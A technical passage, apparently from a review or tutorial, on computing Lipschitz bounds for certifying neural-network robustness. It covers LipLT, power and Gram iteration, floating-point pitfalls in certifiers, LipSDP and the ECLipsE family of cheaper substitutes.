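Multiplying by ‖W₂‖ = 2 gives a bound of 7 for the whole network, compared with 5 for the version that follows the pre-activations. This loses most of that version's improvement on the product bound of 8.

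### Which layers fit

Convolution and average pooling are linear, so they enter the recursion as matrices. Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from each coordinate, divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ is a standard deviation and ε a small constant, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift. If μ and σ are fixed, as they are when a trained network makes predictions, the layer multiplies its input by a diagonal matrix with entries γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds a constant vector, so we can merge it with a neighbouring linear layer. Batch normalization can raise the Lipschitz constant. For example, with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it multiplies differences in that coordinate by about 10. When μ and σ come from the current batch, they change with the inputs and the layer is no longer affine, so a certificate applies to the network with stored statistics.

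Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and each output depends on all the inputs, but the same method still works. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that softmax is the gradient of a convex function, log-sum-exp, and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its Jacobian is therefore symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and subtracting half the identity leaves a remainder with Lipschitz constant ½, just as for ReLU. The eigenvalues in fact never exceed ½, because the absolute values in row i of the Jacobian add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most ½, where p_i is the i-th output probability. Certificates based on the logit margin don't need the softmax layer.

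The bound does not apply directly to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, because this nonlinear operation combines several units and changes the number of coordinates. Combettes and Pesquet represent it as sorting the values in each window in increasing order and keeping the last. Sorting has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their averagedness constant for it is also 1, so we always have to bound the parts of the network before and after the pooling layer separately and multiply the results.

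Pintore and Després offer two ways to keep the chain connected. One uses the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|,

which again consists of a linear part and a remainder. A 2 × 2 window takes two rounds, first along the rows and then along the columns, so one pooling layer counts as two layers in the chain. Splitting the maximum in this way also has a price in Euclidean distance. Each half has norm √2/2, so the bound for a single maximum is √2, although its true constant is 1. Only in the ℓ₁ norm does the split lose nothing. The other method writes the maximum of any number of values as half their sum, plus half the difference between the largest value and the sum of the rest. It needs only one step per pooling layer, but its remainder is a rectangular matrix that depends on the input and has a norm above 1 in general.

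The bound does not extend to standard dot-product attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs. For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh therefore report only lower estimates from sampled inputs. A Lipschitz bound for a transformer requires either a limited input region or a different form of attention.

### Other norms

The one-layer bound, the recursion and the comparison with the product bound all hold in every p-norm for activations that act on each unit separately. But power iteration, the fast method Fazlyab and colleagues use to compute the norms, works only for Euclidean distance.

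The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms allow a tighter bound, because taking the absolute value of every entry of a matrix does not change either norm. For each way of cutting the chain, Pintore and Després take the absolute value of every entry in each block, multiply the blocks and take the norm of the product. This relies on the activation acting on each unit separately. The average over all cuts is never larger than the bound of Combettes and Pesquet in the same norm. In the three-matrix example, every cut gives the product diag(4, 2), so the new bound in the ℓ∞ norm is 4, which is exact, while the Combettes and Pesquet bound is still 5.

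On 1,000 random networks of the same shape as before, the older average was 0.45 times the product bound in the ℓ∞ norm, and the new one was 0.29 times. The largest norm over all slope combinations was 0.14 times the product bound, so even the new average was about twice as high as necessary. The new average also requires computing a separate norm for each of the 2^k cuts, because the norm of the whole chain does not separate into block norms that the recursion could reuse.

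Pintore and Després also tested a family of ReLU networks that approximate x² between 0 and 1. The networks' slope on that interval stays below 2 at every depth, but both the product bound and the bound of Combettes and Pesquet grow exponentially with the number of layers. The version with absolute values is exact for one choice of weights, but grows linearly with depth for another that gives the same function on the interval.

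## Computing the matrix norms, and whether the guarantee survives

The LipLT recursion requires the spectral norm of every block of consecutive weight matrices, such as W₂W₁W₀, at every training step. A singular value decomposition would give these norms exactly, but the matrices would have to be written out in full, and the full matrices of convolutions are huge. In one network that Fazlyab and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, the first layer is a convolution with only 864 weights. It maps 3,072 input values to 32,768 output values, so its full matrix would have about 100 million entries.

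### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates the norm of a matrix A without writing it out. It starts with a random vector x and repeats the update

x ← AᵀAx / ‖AᵀAx‖.

Each round multiplies the component of x along the i-th right singular vector of A by σᵢ², where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value. The component for σ₁ therefore comes to dominate, and after N rounds ‖Ax‖ is an estimate of ‖A‖. For A = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with equal components, the estimate is 1.58 before the first round and 1.955, 1.997 and 1.9998 after one, two and three rounds.

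When A is a block of layers, multiplying x by A means passing x forward through those layers, without biases or activations. Multiplying the result by Aᵀ means passing it backward through the same layers. For a convolution, the backward pass is a transposed convolution, a standard operation in deep learning libraries. We therefore never have to form the matrix of a convolution or multiply two weight matrices.

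The number of rounds needed depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values, σ₂/σ₁. Each round multiplies the size of the unwanted second component, relative to the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)². If the ratio is ½, one round reduces the second component's relative size to a quarter, but if the ratio is 0.99, reducing it to a tenth takes about 115 rounds.

A few rounds per training step can be enough, because each step changes the weights only slightly, so the old x is usually still a good starting point. Fazlyab and colleagues save one vector for each block and continue from it at the next step. They use 10 rounds per step for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 5 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

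Starting from a saved vector can also make the estimate temporarily too low. Suppose training changes a matrix from diag(2.1, 2) to diag(1.9, 2), and the saved vector has components 1 and 10⁻⁶. The norm is now 2, but the estimate stays near 1.9 until the second component has grown. Each round increases that component's size relative to the first by a factor of (2/1.9)², or 1.108, so the two become equal only after about 135 rounds, which is 27 training steps at 5 rounds per step.

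### Differentiating a norm

The norm of A is the largest value of uᵀAv over all unit vectors u and v, attained at the leading left and right singular vectors, u₁ and v₁. If A changes by a small matrix dA, the best u and v change too, but near a maximum this affects the value only to second order. To first order, the norm therefore changes by u₁ᵀ dA v₁, so its derivative with respect to A is the outer product u₁v₁ᵀ. For diag(2, 1), the derivative has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so a small change to any other entry leaves the norm unchanged to first order.

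If W_j is a weight matrix inside a block, the block's matrix can be written as A = B W_j C. The derivative of A's spectral norm with respect to W_j is then (Bᵀu₁)(Cv₁)ᵀ, where Cv₁ is v₁ passed forward to layer j and Bᵀu₁ is u₁ passed backward to it. Automatic differentiation of the final forward pass gives this result if it treats x as a constant.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) criticizes power iteration because its gradient ignores how the vectors depend on the weights. This omission makes no difference once x has converged, for the second-order reason above. If the iteration stops before x converges, however, the result is the gradient of ‖Ax‖ for a fixed x, which only approximates the gradient of the norm.

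The formula also assumes that σ₁ > σ₂. In the three-matrix example from the previous section, W₁W₀ = diag(2, 2), so every unit vector is a leading singular vector. The norm has a kink there, just as max(a, b) has one at a = b. Any matching pair u₁ and v₁ still gives a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at a kink of a convex function, but which pair power iteration finds depends on its starting vector.

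A subgradient step may not reduce the norm at all when the two largest singular values are tied. With x = (1, 0), the step changes diag(2, 2) to diag(2 − t, 2), whose norm is still 2 for small t. The same happens at every tie, because subtracting a rank-one matrix can't bring the largest singular value below the original second-largest. The next step can lower the other entry, so training can still progress, though less smoothly. Ties are probably common in regularized networks, since a penalty on the largest singular value pushes it down towards the next one. They have little effect on the estimate of the norm, because if x mixes the two leading singular vectors, ‖Ax‖ lies between σ₂ and σ₁, which are almost equal near a tie.

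### What LipLT costs

For weight matrices W₀ to W_L, the product bound needs L + 1 norms and LipLT needs (L + 1)(L + 2)/2. Each norm takes N forward and N backward passes plus a final forward pass, so every matrix in a block accounts for 2N + 1 passes. The blocks that end at W_i contain (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 matrices in total, and summing over i gives

(2N + 1)(L + 1)(L + 2)(L + 3)/6

passes through single layers. Fazlyab and colleagues print (L + 1)(L + 3)(L + 5)/6 for the second part of this formula, which must be a mistake. For a single matrix (L = 0) their version gives 2.5 instead of 1.

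The CIFAR-10 network has eight weight matrices, so L = 7. With N = 5, LipLT needs 36 norms and 1,320 passes, while the product bound needs 8 norms and 88 passes.

Most of these passes can run at the same time. In a network with three matrices, the vectors for W₀, W₁W₀ and W₂W₁W₀ all go through W₀, so the GPU can process them together as one batch. The vector for W₀ has then finished its forward pass, and those for W₁ and W₂W₁ join the other two at W₁. In general, (i + 1)(L − i + 1) vectors go through W_i together. For the CIFAR-10 network that is at most 20, far fewer than the 512 images in a training batch. With this batching, LipLT needs 88 sequential steps, the same number as the product bound, so its running time is of order LN as long as the GPU can process each batch in about the time it takes to process a single vector. Sorting and concatenating the vectors takes on the order of L³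 operations, each of which takes little compute. Computing separate constants for each pair of classes requires further backward passes.

Fazlyab and colleagues timed the method on networks with 9 to 15 weight layers and found that the time grew linearly with depth, as this analysis predicts, and also with the number of power iterations.

They then varied N while keeping the other training settings fixed. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent, for perturbations of size 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other two datasets:

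| Rounds per step (N) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.94 | 63.27 | 16.78 |
| 2 | 59.15 | 63.72 | 17.94 |
| 5 | 61.64 | 64.16 | 17.98 |
| 10 | 61.98 | 63.77 | 17.66 |

Using 10 rounds instead of 1 takes seven times as many passes. On MNIST this raised certified accuracy by 4 percentage points, but on the other datasets the gain was at most 1.2 points and certified accuracy was highest at N = 5. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

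### Power iteration errs on the unsafe side

Power iteration never overestimates a norm, apart from rounding, because ‖Ax‖ cannot exceed ‖A‖ when x has length 1. But a certificate needs an estimate that is never too low. The theorem behind LipLT holds for exact norms, and if we replace them with values that are too low, the result may no longer be an upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiably robust networks, describes this as a design-level concern that affects several methods.

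Small errors in individual norms also compound, because each term in the LipLT average multiplies up to L + 1 norms. If each norm is up to 1 per cent too low in a network with eight weight matrices, the bound can be up to 7.7 per cent too low and the certified radius up to 8.4 per cent too large.

A certificate can still be valid when the computed norms are too low, because LipLT usually exceeds the true constant. In the three-matrix example, the bound is 5 and the true constant is 4, so the result would still be valid if every norm were 7 per cent too low. But we generally don't know the true constant, and when LipLT is exact there is no margin for error.

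Delattre and colleagues measured the underestimation on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Power iteration's estimate was too low at every round they checked. It took at least 90 rounds to match the exact value to machine precision, usually more than 2,000, and in some runs up to 5,000. Going from 10 to 100 rounds reduced the relative error by only a factor of ten. Large random matrices are a hard case because their leading singular values lie close together, but the problem also appeared in a trained network. For one convolution of ResNet18, an image classifier, a formula by Singla and others that should give an upper bound returned 2.03 after 50 rounds of power iteration, below the reference value of 2.05. The reference value also came from power iteration, so the true norm is at least 2.05.

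How much this matters for LipLT's published results depends on how many rounds the final evaluation used. Fazlyab and colleagues list the rounds per training step but not the number for evaluation. If evaluation continued from the saved vectors, the error is probably small, because one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 98 steps, or 490 rounds of power iteration, and the weights barely move by the end of training, when the learning rate has fallen to 10⁻⁶. If it instead ran five rounds from a new random vector, the error could be much larger. The table above is weak evidence against a large effect. If truncation had strongly inflated the certified radii, certified accuracy should have been highest at N = 1, but it was lowest there, though changing N also changes how the network trains.

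Power iteration can underestimate the norm. More rounds reduce the error, but power iteration alone cannot guarantee that the error is zero, so a strict certificate requires a method that approaches the norm from above.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues propose such a method. Its starting point is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. It is therefore never smaller than σ₁. The Gram matrix GᵀG has the squares of the singular values of G as its own singular values, so repeatedly forming Gram matrices makes the largest one dominate. Starting from G⁽¹⁾ = A, the method computes

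G⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = G⁽ᵗ⁾ᵀG⁽ᵗ⁾,

and the bound at stage t is the 2^(t−1)-th root of the Frobenius norm of G⁽ᵗ⁾. In terms of the singular values of A, this equals

(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t),

which is at least σ₁ at every stage. For diag(2, 1), the first four values are 2.236, 2.031, 2.001 and 2.000002.

For a matrix with n singular values, the bound at stage t is at most n^(1/2^t) times σ₁, with equality when all the singular values are equal. With 1,000 singular values, the bound at stage 10 is therefore at most 0.7 per cent too high. On the random matrices, Gram iteration always reached the exact value to machine precision in fewer than 15 rounds.

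The singular values of the successive matrices grow so quickly that they would soon overflow. A singular value of 10 becomes 10⁶⁴ at stage 7, beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The program therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each stage and stores the logarithm of that norm. It must multiply these factors back in at the end, or the result would not be an upper bound.

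Gram iteration also works better when singular values are tied. The derivative of its bound is a weighted sum of the outer products uᵢvᵢᵀ, with weights proportional to σᵢ^(2^t − 1). At diag(2, 2), both diagonal entries get the same weight, so a small gradient step lowers both and reduces the norm.

Its drawback is that it needs the matrix itself. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues reduce the size of the problem with a Fourier transform. If the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image (circular padding), the transform splits its matrix into one small block per frequency, and the norm of the full matrix is the largest of the block norms. A convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image gives 1,024 blocks of size 64 × 64, which a GPU can process in parallel.

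Most networks pad the image with zeros instead. The circular formula for the original image size may not give an upper bound then, but we can restore the guarantee by enlarging the image with a border of zeros as wide as the kernel's reach. A circular convolution on the enlarged image gives the same values within the original area, and neither adding zeros nor cropping increases the length of a vector. The circular norm at the larger size is therefore an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded layer.

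Gram iteration is fast enough for training. Delattre and colleagues used it to bound the norms of all layers in ResNet152 in 0.26 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for 100 rounds of power iteration and 725 seconds for exact singular values. They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose norm exceeded 1. An epoch took 31.9 seconds with Gram iteration, 95.0 with power iteration and 11.4 without a penalty. Test accuracy was 93.5 per cent with Gram iteration and 93.3 without the penalty. An older closed-form upper bound by Araujo and others overestimates the norms, so using it constrained some layers more than intended, and accuracy fell to 90.7 per cent.

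These experiments bound each layer separately, whereas LipLT needs the norms of blocks. Circular convolutions on images of the same size would be easy to combine by multiplying their small matrices at each frequency. This shortcut doesn't cover the networks that Fazlyab and colleagues use, because they also contain strides of 2 (which skip every second output position) and fully connected layers.

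A final certificate needs the norms only once, though, so a direct calculation is plausible. In the CIFAR-10 network, every block has at most 16,384 values on its smaller side. Passing that many unit vectors through a block and back gives its Gram matrix, which has at most 268 million entries and takes up about 2.1 gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Fazlyab and colleagues trained on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, so computing upper bounds on all 36 norms after training looks feasible. Power iteration could still be used during training, where an underestimate affects only how well the network trains.

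### Programming errors and rounding

A correct algorithm can still produce false certificates if the program has errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code of GloRo, a method by Leino and others that trains networks with the product bound. In an ordinary MNIST network, they repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU, this changes neither the function nor the product bound. The GloRo code, however, mishandled the small weights and computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It correctly classified and certified 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second error made the code certify any output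 whose scores were all equal, at any radius. A third error came from rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant zero for extremely small weights.

Tobler and colleagues replaced this code with a certifier whose correctness they proved in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so its calculation involves no rounding. The proof assumes that the network also computes with exact real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation.

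*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from the verified program, so the looseness of a Lipschitz bound does not always absorb such small errors. For three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates occurred at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. At the radii normally used for these networks, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

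An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the large intermediate numbers amplified the rounding errors about a million times. For 24 certified images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 (7.9 per cent) on CIFAR-10.

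A network with rounding has no Lipschitz constant, because two arbitrarily close inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so using a larger constant can't solve this problem. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the certified radius. The logit margin then has to cover both the change in the exact outputs and the rounding error. Murray computes the norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, with a proof that the result is never below the true norm. This is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions, and certification takes milliseconds per input. The stricter check lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. Murray verified the theory with a proof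 assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not verified.

Low precision can also enter during training. LipNeXt, a recent design discussed in *Lipschitz Thinking*, uses it to enforce its Lipschitz limit with less computation, so whether the limit holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Murray's certifier covers fully connected ReLU networks and uses the norms of single weight matrices. Adapting it to LipLT would also require tracking the rounding errors from computing the blocks, including blocks that contain convolutions.

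## Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming, and cheaper substitutes

The transformed bound does not use the fact that the activation acts on each unit separately, so it gives 3 instead of 2 for the ReLU layer with W = diag(2, 1) and G = diag(1, 2). LipSDP, a semidefinite program that Fazlyab and others introduced in 2019, uses this fact by describing each hidden unit with its own inequality. It then finds the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities.

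### An inequality for each hidden unit

Take two inputs to the network. Let u be the difference they make to the input of one hidden unit, and v the difference they make to its output. The slope limits put v between αu and βu, so v − αu and βu − v never have opposite signs:

(v − αu)(βu − v) ≥ 0.

If the input to a ReLU changes by u and its output changes by v, then v(u − v) ≥ 0, which means that v lies between 0 and u.

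To describe a whole layer, multiply the inequality for unit i by a non-negative number tᵢ and add the results. With u and v now standing for vectors, and T for the diagonal matrix of the multipliers tᵢ, the sum is

(α + β)uᵀTv − αβuᵀTu − vᵀTv ≥ 0.

If all the multipliers are 1, we can rearrange this to ‖v − cu‖² ≤ r²‖u‖², where c is again the midpoint of the slope interval and r is half its width. In other words, ψ has Lipschitz constant r, which is the fact the loop transformation uses. Unequal multipliers add information about the individual units.

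### The matrix inequality

In the layer h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx), an input change d gives u = Wd and moves the output by Hd + Gv. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most √ρ if ‖Hd + Gv‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for every d and v that can occur together. It is enough to find multipliers for which

‖Hd + Gv‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2[(α + β)uᵀTv − αβuᵀTu − vᵀTv] ≤ 0

holds for all vectors d and v, including pairs that the layer can never produce. For the pairs it does produce, the bracket is at least 0, so the rest of the left-hand side is at most 0.

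The left-hand side is a quadratic form in d and v. It is never positive exactly when its matrix is negative semidefinite, written ⪯ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues give the matrix for this residual layer:

```
[ HᵀH − 2αβWᵀTW − ρI     (α + β)WᵀT + HᵀG ]
[ (α + β)TW + GᵀH         GᵀG − 2T         ]  ⪯ 0
```

With the weights fixed, every entry is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so minimizing ρ under such a constraint is a semidefinite program. Semidefinite programs are convex, which means a solver can find the best multipliers.

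For x − ReLU(x), we have H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1. Setting T = 1 makes the off-diagonal entries zero and leaves 1 − ρ and −1 on the diagonal. The smallest permitted ρ is 1, so the bound is exact.

In the diagonal example, the matrix separates into one 2 × 2 block per unit. A unit with input weight w and output weight g requires ρ ≥ w²t²/(2t − g²), and the right-hand side is smallest at t = g², where it equals w²g². With T = diag(1, 4), this minimum is 4 for both units, so LipSDP gives the exact constant of 2. If both units must share one multiplier, the best choice is t = 2.5, which gives a bound of 2.5. Half of the improvement from 3 to 2 therefore comes from using separate multipliers, and the other half from treating the linear and nonlinear parts of the layer together instead of adding two norms.

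LipSDP is never worse than the transformed bound. Write that bound as a + b, with a = ‖H + cGW‖ and b = r‖G‖‖W‖, and let w be the change in the output of ψ. For any positive ε,

‖(H + cGW)d + Gw‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖(H + cGW)d‖² + (1 + 1/ε)‖Gw‖².

For ε = b/a, the right-hand side is at most (a + b)²‖d‖². This proof uses only one property of the activation, ‖w‖² ≤ r²‖u‖², which is the constraint with equal multipliers. The transformed bound therefore corresponds to one permitted choice of T, so the best choice of T gives a bound at least as tight. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives the same result for LipLT and the whole-network version of LipSDP.

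LipSDP still depends only on the weights and the slope limits, so its bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) remains 2.

### Why T has to be diagonal

The most accurate version of LipSDP published in 2019 also allowed multipliers that link pairs of units, but these relied on an invalid constraint. The units share one activation function, so at a single network input, the slope between the values at two different units also lies in [α, β]. A Lipschitz bound depends on how the units' values change between two network inputs, and the original paper wrongly applied the same constraint to those changes.

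Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error. Suppose the inputs to two ReLU units are (0, 1) for one network input and (−1.5, 0) for another. Then u = (1.5, 1) and v = (0, 1), so the first unit's input moves further but its output doesn't move at all. The linked term is

2(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) − 2(v₁ − v₂)² = −1 − 2 = −3,

although the original lemma requires it to be at least 0. Pauli and colleagues print −2 for this value, but only the sign matters.

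They also give a network for which the original program fails completely:

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − ½.

Between −π/2 and π/2, the network matches the cosine to within 0.085, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both hidden units have input weight −1, so the linking matrix T = (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1) gives TW = 0. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive ρ, so the program would certify this cosine-like function as almost constant. With a diagonal T, the bound is 1.

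The two remaining sound versions are LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier for each hidden unit, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one for each layer. In the diagonal example, they give bounds of 2 and 2.5, respectively.

### Why the program grows

For a network with weight matrices W₀ to W_L and slopes in [0, 1], let v₀ be the change in the input and v_k the change in the output of the k-th activation layer. LipSDP finds the smallest ρ for which some non-negative diagonal matrices T₁ to T_L satisfy

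‖W_Lv_L‖² + 2 Σ_{k=1}^{L} v_kᵀT_k(W_{k−1}v_{k−1} − v_k) ≤ ρ‖v₀‖²

for all vectors v₀ to v_L. The matrix of this quadratic form has one row for each input value and each hidden unit, so it grows with both depth and width. An MNIST network with 300 hidden units needs 1,084 rows. In the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, the input and the first convolution alone account for 35,840 rows, or about 1.3 billion entries.

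ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, put the cost of the semidefinite step in their training method at the cube of the number of activations. Doubling either the depth or the width would then multiply the cost by about eight. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the growth with depth exponential, but that is too strong. LipSDP runs in polynomial time, as Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out.

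Chordal splitting reduces the computation by using the sparsity of the matrix. Each v_k appears together only with its neighbours v_{k−1} and v_{k+1}, so all nonzero blocks lie on or next to the diagonal. A matrix with this pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices that each cover only two neighbouring blocks. For 100 layers of 100 units, about 100 constraints with 200 rows each can replace one constraint with some 10,000 rows, and the bound doesn't change. The small constraints share variables, though, so they still have to be solved together. Fazlyab and colleagues consider the method too slow for large networks and unsuitable for training.

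Wang, Hu, Havens and others (2024) instead turned LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem, EP-LipSDP. LipSDP requires a symmetric matrix to be negative semidefinite, which is true exactly when its largest eigenvalue is at most 0. We can therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on any positive largest eigenvalue, and minimize ρ plus that penalty with ordinary gradient steps.

The result can give a valid bound even before the eigenvalue reaches 0. If the eigenvalue is still some ε > 0, the inequality above fails by at most ε(‖v₀‖² + … + ‖v_L‖²). The product bound limits each ‖v_k‖ to a known multiple R_k of ‖v₀‖, so raising ρ by ε(1 + R₁² + … + R_L²) restores the guarantee.

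This correction requires an eigenvalue estimate that is not too low. The Lanczos method, a fast iterative way to estimate the largest eigenvalue, can give one that is, because it approaches the true value from below, as power iteration does for a norm. Exact eigenvalues avoid this problem but take much more computation. On ResNet18 and ImageNet, ul Abdeen and colleagues compared LipDiff, an implementation of the eigenvalue form, with GloRo's product bound. LipDiff took 29,648 seconds and 116.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2,157 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for GloRo. The variant with exact eigenvalues could not run.

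The size of the program also matters in control engineering, where a network is often one part of a feedback system. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines a decomposition of the full condition with fast Lipschitz estimates. The size of the final matrix inequalities depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth.

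### Replacing the search with a formula

Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, so a formula that always produces such multipliers can replace the solver, although its bound is looser than the solver's.

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, goes through the network one layer at a time. At each layer it keeps a matrix M_k for which

v_kᵀM_kv_k ≤ ‖v₀‖².

For an input change of length 1, this confines v_k to an ellipsoid. The procedure starts with M₀ = I and repeats two steps, in which Λ_k is a diagonal matrix of multipliers:

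Γ_k = W_kM_k⁻¹W_kᵀ,

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_kΓ_kΛ_k.

The first step describes the change y = W_kv_k in the pre-activations. For any vector s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |sᵀy| ≤ q‖v₀‖, where q² = sᵀΓ_ks. The second step adds the activation. Let v be the change after it, and set s = Λ_kv. The slope limits imply vᵀΛ_kv ≤ sᵀy, so

vᵀM_{k+1}v ≤ 2sᵀy − q² ≤ 2q‖v₀‖ − q² ≤ ‖v₀‖².

The next ellipsoid is therefore valid too. After the last weight matrix, the Lipschitz bound is √‖Γ_L‖. Syed and Hu prove that every choice of Λ_k that keeps M_{k+1} positive definite gives a feasible point of LipSDP, a set of multipliers that satisfies the full matrix inequality.

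The original ECLipsE finds each multiplier Λ_k by solving a small semidefinite program involving the weights of two consecutive layers. With one hidden layer, this is the same as LipSDP. In deeper networks, it may miss the best combination of multipliers because it fixes the early ones before it uses the later layers' weights.

ECLipsE-Fast avoids solving even the small programs by setting Λ_k = I/‖Γ_k‖. With this choice M_{k+1} is at least I/‖Γ_k‖, so ‖Γ_{k+1}‖ is at most ‖W_{k+1}‖²‖Γ_k‖, and the final bound cannot exceed the product bound. The product bound also corresponds to a feasible point of LipSDP, and Syed and Hu show that its multipliers are I/(‖W₀‖² ⋯ ‖W_k‖²).

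In the diagonal example, Γ₀ = diag(4, 1), so ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ₀ = ¼I. This gives M₁ = diag(¼, 7/16) and Γ₁ = diag(4, 64/7). The resulting bound is √(64/7), or about 3.02, which is below the product bound of 4 but slightly above the transformed bound of 3.

### The family of Syed and Hu

ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ_k to the multiple of the identity that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M_{k+1}. Syed and Hu object that this ignores the next weight matrix, which determines the directions that matter for the final bound. Their first variant, ECLipsE-SN, sets Λ_k = cI/‖Γ_k‖ for any c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. In the diagonal example, c = 1.6 lowers the bound from 3.02 to 2.5, the lowest that any multiple of the identity can give.

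Three other variants give the units different multipliers:

- ECLipsE-GC divides c by the sum of the absolute values in each row of Γ_k. The Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues from such row sums, guarantees that M_{k+1} stays positive definite.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the units before taking the row sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift handles the diagonal of Γ_k exactly and uses a norm only for the rest.

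With c = 1, ECLipsE-GC sets Λ₀ = diag(¼, 1) in the diagonal example and gives a bound of 2. The diagonal entries of Λ₀ are the optimal LipSDP multipliers divided by ρ = 4.

Syed and Hu compared the variants on four MNIST networks from the original ECLipsE paper and on random networks. On the MNIST networks, they set c to 1.3 for SN, 1.99 for GC and GCS, and 1.7 for Shift. On the random networks, they set c to 1 for SN, GC and GCS, and 2 for Shift, so SN is the same as ECLipsE-Fast there.

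| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 200 | 19.66 | 19.29 | 20.58 | 19.28 | 19.04 |
| MNIST, 300 | 19.50 | 18.75 | 20.82 | 19.20 | 18.44 |
| MNIST, 400 | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

The best variant lowers the MNIST bounds by 3 to 8 per cent. It lowers the random network's bound by 9 per cent, or only about 0.1 per cent per layer. No variant gives the smallest bound in every case, but each result is a valid upper bound, so we can compute all of them and keep the smallest. The tables contain no LipSDP values, so they don't show how loose the bounds still are.

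GC and GCS also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because they replace the largest singular value with row sums. All these tests used fully connected networks. Large convolutions would be harder to handle, since the row sums require the entries of Γ_k, and each M_k contains the inverse of the one before it. LipLT requires more norms, but power iteration can compute them without writing out any matrix.

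### Refining the loop bound

Separate multipliers can also tighten the transformed bound without a solver. Its loose term is r‖G‖‖W‖, which limits how far Gψ(Wx) can move. Choose a diagonal matrix T with GᵀG ⪯ T, meaning that wᵀGᵀGw ≤ wᵀTw for every vector w. If w is the change in the output of ψ, each entry satisfies |wᵢ| ≤ r|uᵢ|, so

‖Gw‖² ≤ wᵀTw ≤ r²uᵀTu ≤ r²‖WᵀTW‖ · ‖d‖².

The middle step works only because T is diagonal. Fazlyab and colleagues thus obtain the refined loop bound

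L ≤ ‖H + cGW‖ + r‖WᵀTW‖^½.

Setting T = ‖G‖²I gives the transformed bound again. Alternatively, each diagonal entry of T can be the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of GᵀG. In the diagonal example, this gives T = diag(1, 4) and WᵀTW = diag(4, 4), so the bound is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2.

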